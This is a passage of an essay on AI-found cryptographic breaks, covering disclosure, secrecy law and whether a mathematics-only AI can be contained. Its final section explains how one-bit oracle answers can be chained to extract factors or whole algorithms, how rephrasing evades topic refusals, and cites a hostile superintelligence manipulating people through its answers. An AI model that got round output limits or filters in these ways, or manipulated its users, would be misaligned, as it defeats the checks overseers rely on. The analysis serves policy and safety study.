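The American timetable puts secrecy first, as Mosca's rule implies it should. According to Digital Watch's *US sets post-quantum cryptography deadlines for federal systems*, the executive order requires federal agencies to move their most important systems to post-quantum key exchange by 31 December 2030 and to post-quantum signatures by 31 December 2031. Agencies have until 2035 to finish the rest. *NIST issues roadmap for transition to post-quantum encryption standards* (Dille, 2026) reports that NIST published a roadmap in October 2026 to help organisations plan the change.

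In the example above, the ministry's four years roughly match the 2030 deadline. If it waited until the end of 2035, *y* would be nine years, and the forecast break would put seven years of its messages at risk instead of two. Google has recommended finishing by 2029, according to *NSA urges immediate encryption upgrade after private AI warnings* (Sabin, 2026).

Web browsing is well ahead of the official timetable. Already, 70 per cent of browser traffic to Cloudflare uses ML-KEM, and it would stay secret even if someone could break elliptic curves today. Most of that traffic also uses an older method, so an ordinary computer couldn't read it by exploiting a flaw in ML-KEM alone. Martin reports that the panel of cryptographers who reviewed Anthropic's lattice papers recommends combining two schemes in this way, each based on different mathematics.

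That figure doesn't cover signatures, because ML-KEM only sets up keys. A browser can use ML-KEM to agree on a key with a site that proves its identity using RSA. Anyone who could forge the site's RSA signature could pose as the site and agree on a key directly with the victim. The figure also leaves out older recordings and all traffic that doesn't pass through a browser.

Some equipment will be especially slow to change because its manufacturer fixed the cryptography for its whole working life. The NSA wants buyers to insist on "cryptographic agility", the ability to swap one algorithm for another quickly. This would reduce *y* whatever the next break is. For systems that can't yet move to post-quantum schemes, the agency suggests longer keys, such as 3,072-bit RSA. Longer keys would help against a faster sieve but very little against a structural collapse.

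### When someone else finds it

The advantage of a secret result can also end because another researcher has the same idea. It took many years for someone else to rediscover differential cryptanalysis, a way of attacking ciphers in which both parties share a key.

The method compares what a cipher does to two slightly different messages. Ciphers often combine a piece of the message with a piece of the key by writing 1 where their bits differ and 0 where they match. If the key piece is 0011, for example, the message piece 1010 becomes 1001 and 0110 becomes 0101. The two message pieces differ in only their first two bits both before and after this step, so the attacker can follow the difference without knowing the key.

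The next step in the Data Encryption Standard (DES), the American standard from 1977, replaces each group of bits using a table. This changes the difference, but not completely at random. In one table, a particular input difference produces one specific output difference a quarter of the time. An attacker who follows likely differences through the cipher can eventually deduce parts of the key.

*The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (Coppersmith, 1994), written by one of IBM's designers, reveals that they knew all this by 1974. They made sure that no difference would get through a table in the same way more than a quarter of the time, and that any pattern would have to pass through many tables. At those odds, a pattern would get through 20 tables about once in a trillion attempts. As a result, the best publicly known attack of this kind on DES needed about 160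 trillion messages, chosen by the attacker and encrypted with the victim's key.

After talking to the NSA, IBM decided not to explain its design, because the explanation would have revealed the method and weakened an American advantage over other countries. IBM was concealing a defence, though many people suspected a back door. Whoever holds a secret attack can strengthen their own systems against it while leaving everyone else's exposed, although a careful outsider may notice the strengthening. Researchers later worked out several of IBM's design rules by studying the tables.

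Some of the ideas became public in 1988, when Bert den Boer attacked a short version of FEAL, a cipher from the Japanese company NTT. Sean Murphy published the method in 1990, about 16 years after IBM discovered it, and Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, who had been working on it since 1988, followed soon after. In *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard*, Biham and Shamir count 18 years, ending when Coppersmith told them that IBM had known. The amount of foreign traffic the NSA read this way is not public, but FEAL shows that capable designers elsewhere were still building ciphers that the method could break.

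Another secret lasted much less time. Britain's signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, invented Diffie–Hellman key exchange a year before Diffie and Hellman published it, according to Virus Bulletin's *Weak keys and prime reuse make Diffie-Hellman implementations vulnerable* (2015).

Recent gaps between AI companies have been shorter still. OpenAI and Anthropic announced refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis on the same day, and their researchers separately found the cryptographic weaknesses they reported in December. If rivals' models improve at similar speeds and learn from the same published mathematics, several companies may become able to find a result at about the same time. A holder's lead on a result would then roughly equal its lead in AI plus the time its rivals took to try the same problem.

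In a simple model, adding rivals shortens the holder's expected lead. If one rival would take two years on average to find the same result, with a constant chance of success at any moment, the first of four such rivals working independently would find it in six months on average. The holder would have about a 14 per cent chance of still being the only one to have it after a year. But rivals who rely on the same literature and similar models aren't independent, so they may all succeed at about the same time or all miss the same idea.

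When companies announce similar results close together, secret results can also seem shorter-lived than they are, because the public sees only what companies announce. If a company found a break that nobody else had and kept it secret, there would be no announcements to compare. A company that hears of a rival's result may rush out its own, which makes the gap look shorter than it was. Famous problems also attract many teams at once, whereas an obscure cipher used by a single army may attract only one.

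A second discovery does not necessarily protect the victim. If the second discoverer also keeps the result secret, both can read the same messages for years without knowing about each other. The first discoverer loses its advantage over the second, but the victim remains exposed until it replaces the broken scheme.

Britain limited its use of Ultra intelligence to keep Germany from learning that its codes were broken. A holder that expects others to find the same break soon has less reason to hold back. It would probably start by decrypting messages it had already intercepted, since that reveals nothing to the victim, and then use forgeries while they still worked.

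### Going round the cryptography

Most attackers don't need a mathematical break. They steal passwords, bribe employees or exploit software flaws, and the victim's own computer then decrypts the data for them. If those methods already work, a break may add little.

The cases above partly support this objection. Bletchley Park relied on mistakes by German operators and on captured material as well as mathematics. The NSA's VPN system often needed a password shared by both ends, which analysts looked for in router settings and administrators' messages. Microsoft's licensing service had mistakenly been giving customers certificates that could sign code even without a collision, though Fillinger and Stevens note that these worked directly only on Windows Vista and earlier.

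A break is therefore worth least against a target with careless staff and old software. It is worth more against a careful target, or against thousands of targets at once, because an intruder usually has to get into each network separately and may leave traces there. A break also works on intercepted messages after the senders have deleted their copies and scrapped their computers. Whoever holds a break would probably still want to hack into some networks, and the leaked documents suggest that the NSA used both methods. It planted malware on some VPN devices, while its decryption system apparently worked on many others that nobody had tampered with.

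## Who decides whether a dangerous result is published

The holder of a secret break partly controls how long it stays useful by choosing when to tell other people and whom to tell. In late 2026 AI companies faced this choice twice within a few weeks. Anthropic published its lattice results two weeks after showing them to outside cryptographers. Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses in cryptography now in use, told the US government and kept the details secret.

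### From rumour to publication

Anthropic gave the lattice results to several outside cryptographers on 16 November, according to CIRG, the Cryptography Incident Review Group. It also showed them to the US government early. The next day, cryptographers held a closed meeting at MIT. *AI破解重要加密算法传闻搅动密码学界* (China's Science and Technology Daily, 2026) reports that the posted programme had listed a session on interpreting Anthropic's results, which the organisers later retitled "discussion". An AI commentator noticed the change and took it as a sign of a breakthrough.

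On 25 November the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote on his blog that AI companies almost certainly had at least one major cryptographic result. Two days later he wrote that a company would soon announce a theoretical advance that did not immediately endanger any existing system. He had also heard many rumours about other techniques, some of which would be immediately dangerous if real.

Many people ignored the distinction. A rumour spread that a company had broken 2,048-bit RSA, and on 30 November Elon Musk wrote that he had heard it from several people. Martin reports that the cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi had seen a "very significant" result but noted that it did not concern RSA. Aaronson took the rumours seriously because earlier ones about AI and mathematics had mostly proved right, and because he thought it would be a miracle if every existing scheme survived the new models. The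 second is a reason to expect some scheme to fall, but it is not evidence about RSA in particular.

CIRG, a group of 21 prominent cryptographers that reviews new attacks and advises on how to disclose them, appeared on 29 November. When Anthropic published its four papers the next day, CIRG could release an assessment immediately because some of its members had already had the results for two weeks. 科技日报 asks whether Anthropic would have published so promptly without Aaronson's posts. The dates suggest it might have, since it had shown the work to outsiders nine days before the first post.

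### The two government warnings

On 2 December the NSA told operators of the government's most sensitive networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography. AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some systems in use, and the agency called these, together with quantum computing, "a significant threat".

The same day, the NSA issued a much calmer statement with the White House's cyber office and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. They praised American technology companies at length and judged that the discoveries did not present "an immediate and widespread threat".

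The two warnings are compatible. The first was for people whose messages may have to stay secret for decades, so a break expected in ten years is already a problem for them. The second was for everyone, and its wording leaves some cases open. For example, a government that could recover one key a week at enormous cost would be an immediate threat to a few targets but not a widespread one.

Edoardo Persichetti, a cryptographer at Florida Atlantic University, called such a warning from the NSA about the quantum threat to encryption "quite rare", Paoletto reports in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*. Eight large technology companies endorsed the government's advice the same day. The price of Bitcoin fell sharply.

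NIST (2026) said in a short statement on 3 December that it remained confident in its post-quantum standards. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, points out that the statement seems to refer to the lattice papers and that it names no algorithms. The NSA had also briefed Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, whose chief technical officer, Ollie Whitehouse, was more direct: "that discovery is new, and that discovery is valid" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*).

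Anthropic and OpenAI gave their own account on 5 December, in the joint statement mentioned at the start of the first section.

### What is still secret

| Question | Public answer |
|---|---|
| Where are the weaknesses? | In the underlying mathematics |
| Does anyone use the affected cryptography? | Yes |
| Are NIST's post-quantum standards affected? | No |
| Are the weaknesses related to the lattice papers? | No |
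| Which schemes are affected? | Not disclosed |
| Are they slightly weaker or completely broken? | Not disclosed, though the companies see no immediate threat to the public |
| Would an attack need a quantum computer? | Not disclosed |
| Did both companies find the same weaknesses? | Not disclosed |
| When did they find them? | "In recent months"; the companies are withholding exact dates |

The affected schemes are probably public-key ones, because the companies recommend moving to post-quantum cryptography as the remedy, and it is mainly meant to replace RSA, Diffie–Hellman and elliptic-curve cryptography.

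Filippo Valsorda, who maintains the cryptography library for the Go programming language, concluded that 256-bit elliptic curves were probably broken or much weaker than people had thought. He inferred this from the list of methods that the NSA wanted operators to remove. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes his argument that the attack must run on ordinary computers. He reasoned that a new quantum algorithm would not be a significant threat without big progress on quantum computers, and the NSA did not mention any.

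The list is weaker evidence than it looks. Matishak and Martin report that the NSA had not approved any of those methods for the networks in question, so it may just have been repeating its existing rules. The security writer Bruce Schneier heard from a source he considers reliable that P-256, a widely used 256-bit curve, was broken. Matthew Prince, the head of Cloudflare, received a briefing and told people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves were affected, but this was advice about what to replace and may not describe what he heard.

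Schneier also warned that cryptographers use "broken" differently from other people. The best known general attack on a 256-bit curve takes about 2¹²⁸ steps. If a new attack took 2¹¹⁰ steps, cryptographers would call the curve broken, though a machine performing a billion billion steps a second would need about 41 million years for each key. If the attack took 2⁸⁰ steps, the same machine would need two weeks. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, notes that neither the companies nor the government has explained which kind of break this is.

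The companies' actions may be a better guide than their statements. Both had planned to finish moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography several years from now, but have brought this forward to the first half of 2027, with critical systems earlier. The new dates suggest that they don't expect an attack next month but also don't think a practical one is decades away. They may also be hurrying because they expect their next models to find something worse.

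### Why ordinary disclosure doesn't work

Someone who finds a security bug in software usually tells the maker in private, the maker writes a patch, and the finder then publishes the details, often after about 90 days. A patch for Heartbleed, a bug that let attackers read keys and passwords from servers' memory, was ready to install when the public learned of the bug in 2014.

A mathematical flaw may have no patch, and no company owns elliptic curves or can repair them. Replacing a scheme takes years, so publishing the method of attack after 90 days would give it to criminals long before most people had switched.

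A mathematical attack is also easier to rediscover from a hint. Suppose a rival considers 50 schemes worth attacking, and one serious attempt costs $100,000, as the HAWK work did. Trying them all would cost $5 million, but a hint about which scheme was weak could reduce that to $100,000. The saving would matter little to a government, which would gain more from knowing that success was possible, because it would then have a reason to persist. Without such a reason, Anthropic's model repeatedly stopped working on AES.

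The NSA could give useful advice without naming the weak schemes because the post-quantum standards were ready and would replace every scheme likely to be affected. If the weakness had been in ML-KEM, telling people to stop using it would have revealed where the weakness was. Even the general advice of 2 December was enough for Valsorda to make a specific guess.

Vague warnings also do harm. Soghoian fears that panic will lead to a rushed upgrade, without the years of testing that preceded 2000, when programmers had to fix software that stored only the last two digits of the year. Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, tried to calm people by calling the upgrade a strategic priority rather than an emergency.

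### Publishing and withholding

Anthropic and OpenAI argue that finding weaknesses early "gives defenders time to act". They have restricted access to the findings and are not publishing their methods. They also say they consulted the government closely on what to disclose and when.

This is a good argument for a delay, but its strength depends on how fast defenders move. If a single rival would take two years on average to find the same result, as in the earlier model, a secret would have about a 78 per cent chance of lasting six months but only a 14 per cent chance of lasting four years. Secrecy could therefore protect the companies' own systems, which should be safe by mid-2027, much better than it could protect a hospital or a ministry that needs until 2031. The companies have also set no date for publishing their methods, whereas there is usually a deadline for disclosing a software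 bug.

Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award-winning cryptographer, argued in Fortune on 4 December that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Anthropic and OpenAI cite her essay in their joint statement. Her argument mainly supports continuing to look for attacks, and a company can accept it without publishing what it finds. It also supports publication if adversaries are likely to have the result already, because secrecy would then keep it only from defenders. Vinod Vaikuntanathan, an MIT cryptographer and CIRG member, also wants the strongest models used to attack current cryptographic schemes before adversaries do, and thinks governments should pay for this work.

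CIRG asks companies to report failed attacks, including how much effort they made. Such reports would give defenders some of the benefit of this research without giving anyone a usable attack. A report that a model failed is of little use without details of the effort, because a brief search could easily miss a weakness. Suppose cryptographers think there is a 10 per cent chance that a scheme has a weakness an AI could find. If a search that would have found it 80 per cent of the time finds nothing, the chance falls to about 2 per cent. If the search was so brief that it would have found the weakness only 10 per cent of the time, the chance falls only to about 9 per cent.

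But such reports would make it harder to keep successful attacks secret. If a company tested 20 schemes and reported that 19 had resisted, everyone would know which one to attack. The company could avoid this by reporting only some of the schemes that resisted, or by delaying all its reports, but either would make the reports less useful.

### Proving a result without revealing it

Cryptography offers a partial alternative to publishing a dangerous result. In 1985 Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced zero-knowledge proofs, which convince someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

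The earlier Diffie–Hellman example can show how one works. One party had a secret exponent, 4, and published 13, the remainder of 3⁴ on division by 17. To prove that they know the exponent without revealing it, they can do the following with a sceptic:

1. The prover picks a random number from 0 to 15, say 9, and announces the remainder of 3⁹, which is 14.
2. The sceptic tosses a coin. If it lands heads, the prover must reveal the random number, 9. If it lands tails, the prover must reveal the random number plus the secret exponent, which is 13. (If the sum reaches 16, the prover subtracts 16.)
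3. For heads, the sceptic checks that 3⁹ leaves a remainder of 14. For tails, the sceptic checks that 3¹³ and 14 × 13 leave the same remainder. Both leave 12.

A cheat who doesn't know the exponent can prepare for heads or for tails but not for both, because subtracting one answer from the other would give the exponent. The sceptic therefore catches a cheat half the time, and the chance of surviving 20 rounds is about one in a million. The sceptic learns nothing about the exponent, because each answer is either a random number or the exponent hidden by adding one. (With numbers this small, of course, the sceptic could find the exponent by trial.)

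Someone with a practical break, such as a way to factor 2,048-bit keys, can prove it without revealing the method by factoring a new key that an outsider makes. A theoretical break is harder to demonstrate because nobody can run it. But cryptographers can turn almost any computer check into a zero-knowledge proof, and Lean is a program that checks mathematical proofs. A company could therefore, in principle, prove that it has a particular algorithm and a proof of its speed that Lean accepts, without showing either. Producing a zero-knowledge proof takes far more computing than running the check openly, though, which could be a serious obstacle if the Lean proof is long.

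In March 2026, Google researchers calculated that a quantum computer could break 256-bit elliptic curves in minutes with fewer than 500,000 physical qubits, the basic units of such a machine. Earlier estimates were far higher. The researchers kept their circuits secret and published a zero-knowledge proof that they had circuits of the size they claimed. The proof could not fully establish the number of physical qubits needed, which also depends on assumptions about how reliable future machines will be.

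Google's announcement also revealed which scheme it had attacked and roughly what resources the attack required. A zero-knowledge proof hides the method, but the claim it proves has to be public. Cryptographers can partly hide the target by proving that one of several schemes is weak without revealing which. Such a proof could have replaced rumours and officials' assurances about the undisclosed weaknesses with evidence that anyone could check, though it would still have encouraged rivals to look for them.

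### Knowledge in few hands

Only a small group knows what Anthropic and OpenAI found. It includes the two companies, parts of the US government, and the people they have briefed, such as Prince and Britain's cyber agency. Soghoian understands that outside experts who know the details have promised secrecy and could lose access to further information if they spoke. Independent cryptographers therefore can't check whether the threat is as limited as the companies and the government believe.

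The NSA's position is especially awkward because it both protects American systems and breaks foreign ones. A weakness in a scheme used worldwide puts American systems at risk but also helps the agency spy on others. The US government has a procedure, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, for deciding whether to reveal flaws it discovers. Soghoian thinks it favours secrecy and probably doesn't cover attacks on a scheme's mathematics. He also asks whether the NSA already knew of these weaknesses, though nobody has published evidence that it did. Whitehouse called the discovery new, but an agency that had been using it would be unlikely to say so.

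Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that the NSA was considering a requirement to see significant AI codebreaking results first, and might require security clearances for sensitive work. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), which carries the Reuters report, adds that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already paused such research at the NSA's request. One source said Anthropic paused in October, before the public rumours began.

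OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast that the government should decide "who sees what when". The companies are less accommodating in their joint statement, where they stress that "American labs are not the only research labs". Soghoian told Reuters that foreign companies would do the research that Americans couldn't: "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." By some estimates, Chinese models are about 90 days behind American ones, and one of the sources said the pause had already delayed Anthropic by nearly two months. If those figures are right and Chinese companies are looking for the same attacks, the pause has used up most of the lead in this field.

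The rules would also divide researchers by nationality. According to one source, the government could classify the work of some non-American cryptographers, who would then no longer be allowed to read it. Other governments also have reason to worry. 科技日报 asks how the world can make sure that AI strengthens everyone's security and does not become a secret weapon that a few countries use to read others' messages.

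### What American law can reach

Reuters could not establish whether the NSA's proposals would become formal requirements or who would enforce them. The government has tried to control this kind of knowledge before, mostly without lasting success.

In 1978, at the NSA's request, the US Patent Office imposed a secrecy order on a cipher device invented by George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin. It lifted the order after protests. The American Council on Education set up the Public Cryptography Study Group to find a compromise. In 1981 the group recommended that researchers voluntarily send their papers to the NSA before publication. The agency could ask for changes, which the authors could refuse. Davida, a member of the group, dissented because he thought the restraint unnecessary and harmful to research.

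Some researchers cooperated, but a voluntary system works only while everyone who has the paper cooperates. In 1989 the NSA asked Xerox not to publish a paper by Ralph Merkle on fast ciphers for software. Xerox agreed, but the programmer John Gilmore got a copy and posted it online.

Voluntary review needs only the holder's consent, so it can cover a theorem found by an AI as easily as any other. The pauses of 2026 appear to work in much the same way. They may hold better than the 1981 arrangement because a request to three companies covers much of the most advanced American work, and those companies have many reasons to stay on good terms with the government. The NSA has no such influence over a Chinese company or over someone running a downloaded model at home. Secrecy orders apply only to patent applications, so a company can avoid one by not applying for a patent.

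Nuclear law is much stricter. The Atomic Energy Act restricts all data on the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons unless the government has released it. Such data is "born secret", meaning that the restriction applies as soon as someone produces it, even before any official has seen it. The definition contains no requirement that a person produce the data, so it could plausibly cover an AI's calculation for a particular weapon. It would not cover a factoring method, and it probably would not cover a general improvement to Monte Carlo simulation, even if weapons designers found it useful.

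The courts have never settled whether the government can enforce this rule against someone who works out a secret from public information. In 1979 a magazine called The Progressive planned to print an article on the hydrogen bomb that Howard Morland had put together from public sources and interviews. The government sued, and a federal judge temporarily blocked publication. That September a newspaper printed a letter containing similar information, and the government dropped the case before an appeals court could rule. The magazine published the article in November. A mathematics-only AI would raise the same question, because it too would derive its results without access to secret documents.

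Export controls come closest to covering codebreaking. For much of the twentieth century the United States treated strong encryption as a munition. In 1995 Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student, sued because he needed a licence to publish a cipher he had written. An appeals court panel ruled in 1999 that his source code was protected speech. The court withdrew that decision to rehear the case, but the government relaxed the rules in 2000, before the rehearing took place.

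The Commerce Department's rules still cover tools for defeating cryptography and some unpublished technical information needed to develop them. Sharing that information with a foreign colleague can count as an export even inside the United States. An AI-discovered attack could therefore fall under the rules while it is secret, especially if it comes with working code. The controls generally stop applying to the mathematics once anyone publishes it openly.

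The rules also exempt fundamental research, including mathematics, whose results researchers normally share. But the exemption doesn't apply if the researchers have accepted national-security limits on publication. So a company that voluntarily lets the NSA decide what it may publish could bring its own theorem under export control.

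## Whether a mathematics-only system can be kept from producing such results

Secrecy orders, export controls and voluntary reviews apply only after someone has found a dangerous result. A developer could instead try to restrict a mathematics-only AI so that its users never receive such a result. One of the tightest restrictions anyone has discussed is to let the system answer only yes or no.

### The provability oracle

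Arbital's *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle* describes a mathematics-only system that reports nothing except whether it has found a proof of a given statement from the axioms of Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory. Mathematicians can derive nearly all of their subject from these axioms. Arbital was an online encyclopedia of mathematics and AI safety, and the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote most of this entry.

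The entry is a dialogue. Alice thinks an AI that only answers questions would be safe, while Bob keeps thinking of ways a hostile superintelligence could do harm through its answers. Alice tightens the restrictions each time. In her final version, people choose a statement to prove, and the AI sends its proof to a separate checking program, which outputs 1 if the proof is correct and 0 if it isn't. Nobody sees the proof. Bob agrees that this "might actually work" but says "unfortunately it's now useless".

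Alice replies that the oracle could determine whether the Riemann hypothesis has a proof, and could take mathematics further than people would in two hundred years. Bob answers that at MIRI, Yudkowsky's research institute, "most of our work is in thinking up the theorems, not proving them". The oracle would have advanced the institute's research by perhaps a month. An oracle that also suggested theorems would be more useful, but a hostile AI could then influence people through its suggestions.

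In *Safe but useless*, Yudkowsky compares the oracle to scissors so blunt that they can cut only clay, and says "nobody knows how to do enough good by cutting clay". But *Pivotal acts from Math AIs* quotes him as "extremely interested" in any way to save the world with an AI that only proves theorems.

This is a serious argument against the idea that theorems bring power. If people who have looked hard for a decisive use of proven theorems haven't found one, a would-be conqueror may not find one either. But Bob's standard is very high: a single achievement that gets the world out of danger from AI. An intelligence service would be satisfied with reading a rival's diplomatic cables. Codebreakers also don't have to think up the right theorem, as MIRI does, because the victim's public key already defines the problem they need to solve.

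### STEM AI and misuse

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) considers a less restricted system, STEM AI, which would give full answers. Its developers would train it only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and inspect its internal workings to check that it wasn't reasoning about anything else. Without a detailed model of people, it should be much less able to trick them.

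Hubinger judges every proposal by four criteria, none of which concerns what the owner might do with the system. Two concern the AI's aims: whether the developers are training it towards a goal they would really want, and whether it ends up pursuing that goal. The other two concern competition: whether a leading developer could do the training without losing its lead, and whether the finished system would be useful enough to replace less safe ones.

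Hubinger counts a decisive strategic advantage as a possible benefit, because it could allow heavy investment in making later, more general systems safe. The danger Hubinger describes is a "vulnerable world", in which STEM AI's discoveries make advanced AI much easier to build but no more likely to have good aims. A system could do well on all four criteria and still break codes for its owner, because the paper leaves out misuse, a reasonable omission given that its subject is AI systems with bad aims.

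### Factoring with yes-or-no questions

A small example shows why a one-bit answer is less restrictive than it seems. Take the toy RSA key 3233 and ask whether it has a factor greater than 1 and at most *k*. Its smaller prime factor must be below its square root, which is about 57, so a range ending at 64 is wide enough. Each answer halves the range:

| *k* | Factor greater than 1 and at most *k*? | Where the smallest such factor must be |
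|---|---|---|
| 32 | No | 33 to 64 |
| 48 | No | 49 to 64 |
| 56 | Yes | 49 to 56 |
| 52 | No | 53 to 56 |
| 54 | Yes | 53 or 54 |
| 53 | Yes | 53 |

Six answers give 53, and dividing 3233 by 53 gives 61. The smaller prime in a 2,048-bit key is less than 2¹⁰²⁴, so about 1,024 answers would be enough to factor it. At one answer a minute, that takes about 17 hours. Limiting each answer to one bit slows the release of information, but it doesn't limit the total unless someone also limits the number of questions.

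The same trick can extract a whole algorithm. A user could ask whether any program of a certain length that provably factors numbers quickly starts with the binary digit 0, and then continue digit by digit. A 10-kilobyte program has 80,000 binary digits, so at one answer a second the user would have it in about a day, and it would work on every key. A reader's comment on the Arbital entry describes the general method, comparing the oracle to a good SAT solver and suggesting that users ask for a solution piece by piece.

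The example works only if the user can tell a false statement from a failed search. The oracle reports only that it has found a proof, so silence may mean either. The user can resolve this by also submitting the opposite statement. There is also a short proof that 3233 has no factor from 2 to 32. It equals 53 × 61, and both are prime, so it has no other prime factors.

A much bigger assumption is that the system can find the proofs. The short proofs all start from the factors, so a system that couldn't factor the key would have none to send to the checker. It could try to prove each "no" by testing every possible divisor, but that takes 31 divisions for the first question about 3233 and more than 10³⁰⁰ for a real key. An ideal oracle, which always gave the right answer, would avoid this problem, but nobody can build one. As *No one knows what Peano arithmetic doesn’t know* explains, such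 an oracle, even for the simpler axioms of whole-number arithmetic, could determine whether any program will ever stop. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this.

The example shows that if an AI can factor large keys, restricting it to yes-or-no answers won't stop its user from getting the factors. It is not evidence that an AI can factor such keys.

*Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI* extends the method to questions whose answers have no short proof. Its checker sends the AI a series of random challenges, and an AI with a false answer would almost certainly fail at least one. In principle this works for any problem a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes, including perfect play in many games. The AI must still be powerful enough to find the answer. The essay rates codebreaking by this route as "useful for acquiring capital & power" but not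 as decisive. This is close to Bob's view, and the disagreement is mostly about how much power is worth worrying about.

### Blocking topics

A developer could let the system give full answers but refuse questions about codes or weapons. This would stop careless users and some malicious ones. However, mathematicians routinely restate problems from one field in the language of another, and a user could do the same to avoid a refusal. For example, the problem of breaking the HAWK signature scheme can be written as a question about matrices that doesn't mention HAWK.

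A developer can train a general-purpose model to refuse to attack a cipher that banks use, because its training data covers both the cipher and the banks. A mathematics-only AI has no information about either. Its narrowness makes it look safe but also prevents it from recognizing which problems it should refuse, so the developer would have to add a separate filter with information about which mathematics people depend on.

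No program can determine in every case whether two mathematical statements are equivalent, so no such filter can be perfect. Nobody can build an ideal oracle for much the same reason. A good filter might still catch most dangerous questions, but it would also block many harmless ones. If one question in 10,000 is dangerous, a million questions will include 100 dangerous ones. A filter that blocks 99 per cent of dangerous questions and 1 per cent of the rest would stop 99 of those 100, but it would also block about 10,000 harmless questions, with number theorists affected most.

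Some of the most important results would show no sign of danger that a filter could detect. Kani's theorem, the key to breaking SIKE, appeared in 1997, fourteen years before the method that SIKE was based on. A filter that blocked the theorem then would also have had to block a large part of pure mathematics.

### Reviewing answers before release

Experts could instead read each result before the user gets it. They could draw on more knowledge than a filter and take their time, but even specialists often don't see what a result could be used for. Van Gent and Pulles didn't expect their own theorem to affect HAWK, and American officials cleared Ufimtsev's book for public release a few years before Lockheed used it.

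Review is also slow. The model found its attack on seven-round AES in a week, but two people needed nearly a month to check it. At that rate, a company would need about eight reviewers to keep up with one project that produced such a result every week. Anthropic expects that people may soon become the bottleneck in academic cryptography.

Formal proofs in Lean would speed up the checking, but they wouldn't help reviewers foresee a result's uses. Another AI could look for those uses much faster than a committee could. To do this well, it would have to be good at cryptanalysis, so the developer would have to guard it at least as carefully as the system it was reviewing.

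Reviewers would have even less information with the provability oracle, because a "yes" is the same whether the question was harmless or not. They would have to review the questions and how they relate to each other.

### Limiting users and computation

Developers can also restrict who uses the system. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, it said it would not release the model to the general public, according to The Week's *AI arms race*. Restricting access doesn't require anyone to guess how a theorem might be used, so it avoids the main weakness of filters and reviews. It probably does more than either to keep a powerful system away from criminals.

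Limiting access offers no protection against the people who still have it. A company or government with access could still use a result for its own advantage, and outsiders who might have found the same weakness and warned people about it would no longer have the system. Limiting access also works only until others have similar systems. Of the schemes in CryptanalysisBench with known practical attacks, a model that anyone can download broke about three-quarters as many as the best model did.

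A limit on computation would make large searches impossible. A cap of $10,000 on each project would probably have prevented both of Anthropic's main results in July, which cost about $100,000 each. The cap would have to fall as AI became cheaper. If the price of the same work halved every year, a $100,000 project would cost $6,250 four years later.

The amount of computation used is also a poor guide to a result's importance. Claude found the core of its refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in 14 million tokens (the short pieces of text that a model produces), while the much less important AES result took about a billion. A cap between those two figures would have blocked the AES result but allowed the more important one, though neither was useful to an attacker.

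### What the laboratories have announced

AI companies were preparing for models that could help hackers before models made much progress on the mathematics of encryption. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) reports that the company's models improved from 27 to 76 per cent on a type of hacking contest between August and November 2025. The company expected this trend to continue, so it added layers of safeguards and worked with outside security experts.

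In September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a commitment with the White House that calls for independent audits and "robust internal controls", including monitoring of what the companies' models can do (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The arrangement leaves the companies to regulate themselves.

The joint statement of 5 December described the measures most relevant to codebreaking. Besides restricting access to their findings, Anthropic and OpenAI had tightened security around their most capable models. They were also strengthening safeguards on commercial and internal models to prevent them from helping anyone develop "new attacks on widely used cryptography". Including internal models matters because a company's strongest systems are often available only to its employees. Tighter security matters because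 a thief who copied a model could run it without the company monitoring its use.

The statement doesn't explain how these safeguards work, which is sensible but makes them hard for outsiders to judge. They can restrain customers and most employees, but not the company itself if its leaders want a result or a government persuades them to produce one. Independent audits could help if the auditors looked at how the company used its own models as well as what it sold.

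### The cost to defenders

In the same statement, the two companies defend testing whether their own models can break codes. Johnson reads this defense as a reply to people who want to restrict cryptographic research by American AI companies. The two positions are consistent if the companies' own researchers may look for attacks and customers may not. But independent cryptographers would then lose some of the best tools for testing the schemes everyone relies on. In July, Anthropic had predicted that designers with capable models would continually improve the standards that protect the internet, and had warned that many ciphers in use have had less scrutiny than they deserve.

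Attackers and defenders ask the same mathematical questions, but the answers aren't equally useful to both sides:

| Question | What a defender can do with the answer | What an attacker can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Does this candidate scheme have a weakness? | Reject it before anyone depends on it | Very little, unless defenders adopt it anyway |
| Does this scheme, already in use, have a weakness? | Start replacing it | Use the attack until the replacement is finished |
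| Is breaking this scheme as hard as solving a well-studied problem? | Trust the scheme more | Little, unless someone solves that problem |

The first question gives defenders the clearest advantage. Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June and published it in July, before any product depended on the scheme. If the flaw had been found ten years after HAWK became a standard, replacing the scheme could have taken years. Testing every candidate as thoroughly as HAWK would take very little work compared with changing the world's cryptography. CryptanalysisBench is intended for "stress-testing candidate schemes before deployment", according to a passage quoted in *Measuring LLMs’ Ability to Perform Cryptanalysis* (Schneier, 2026). Schneier considers the results early but worth watching.

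The third question asks for a security reduction, a proof that anyone who could break a scheme could also solve a problem that people believe is hard. Michael Rabin published a scheme with such a proof in 1979. To encrypt a number, the sender squares it and keeps the remainder on division by a public key such as 3233. Suppose someone had a machine that could undo this. They could use it to factor the key:

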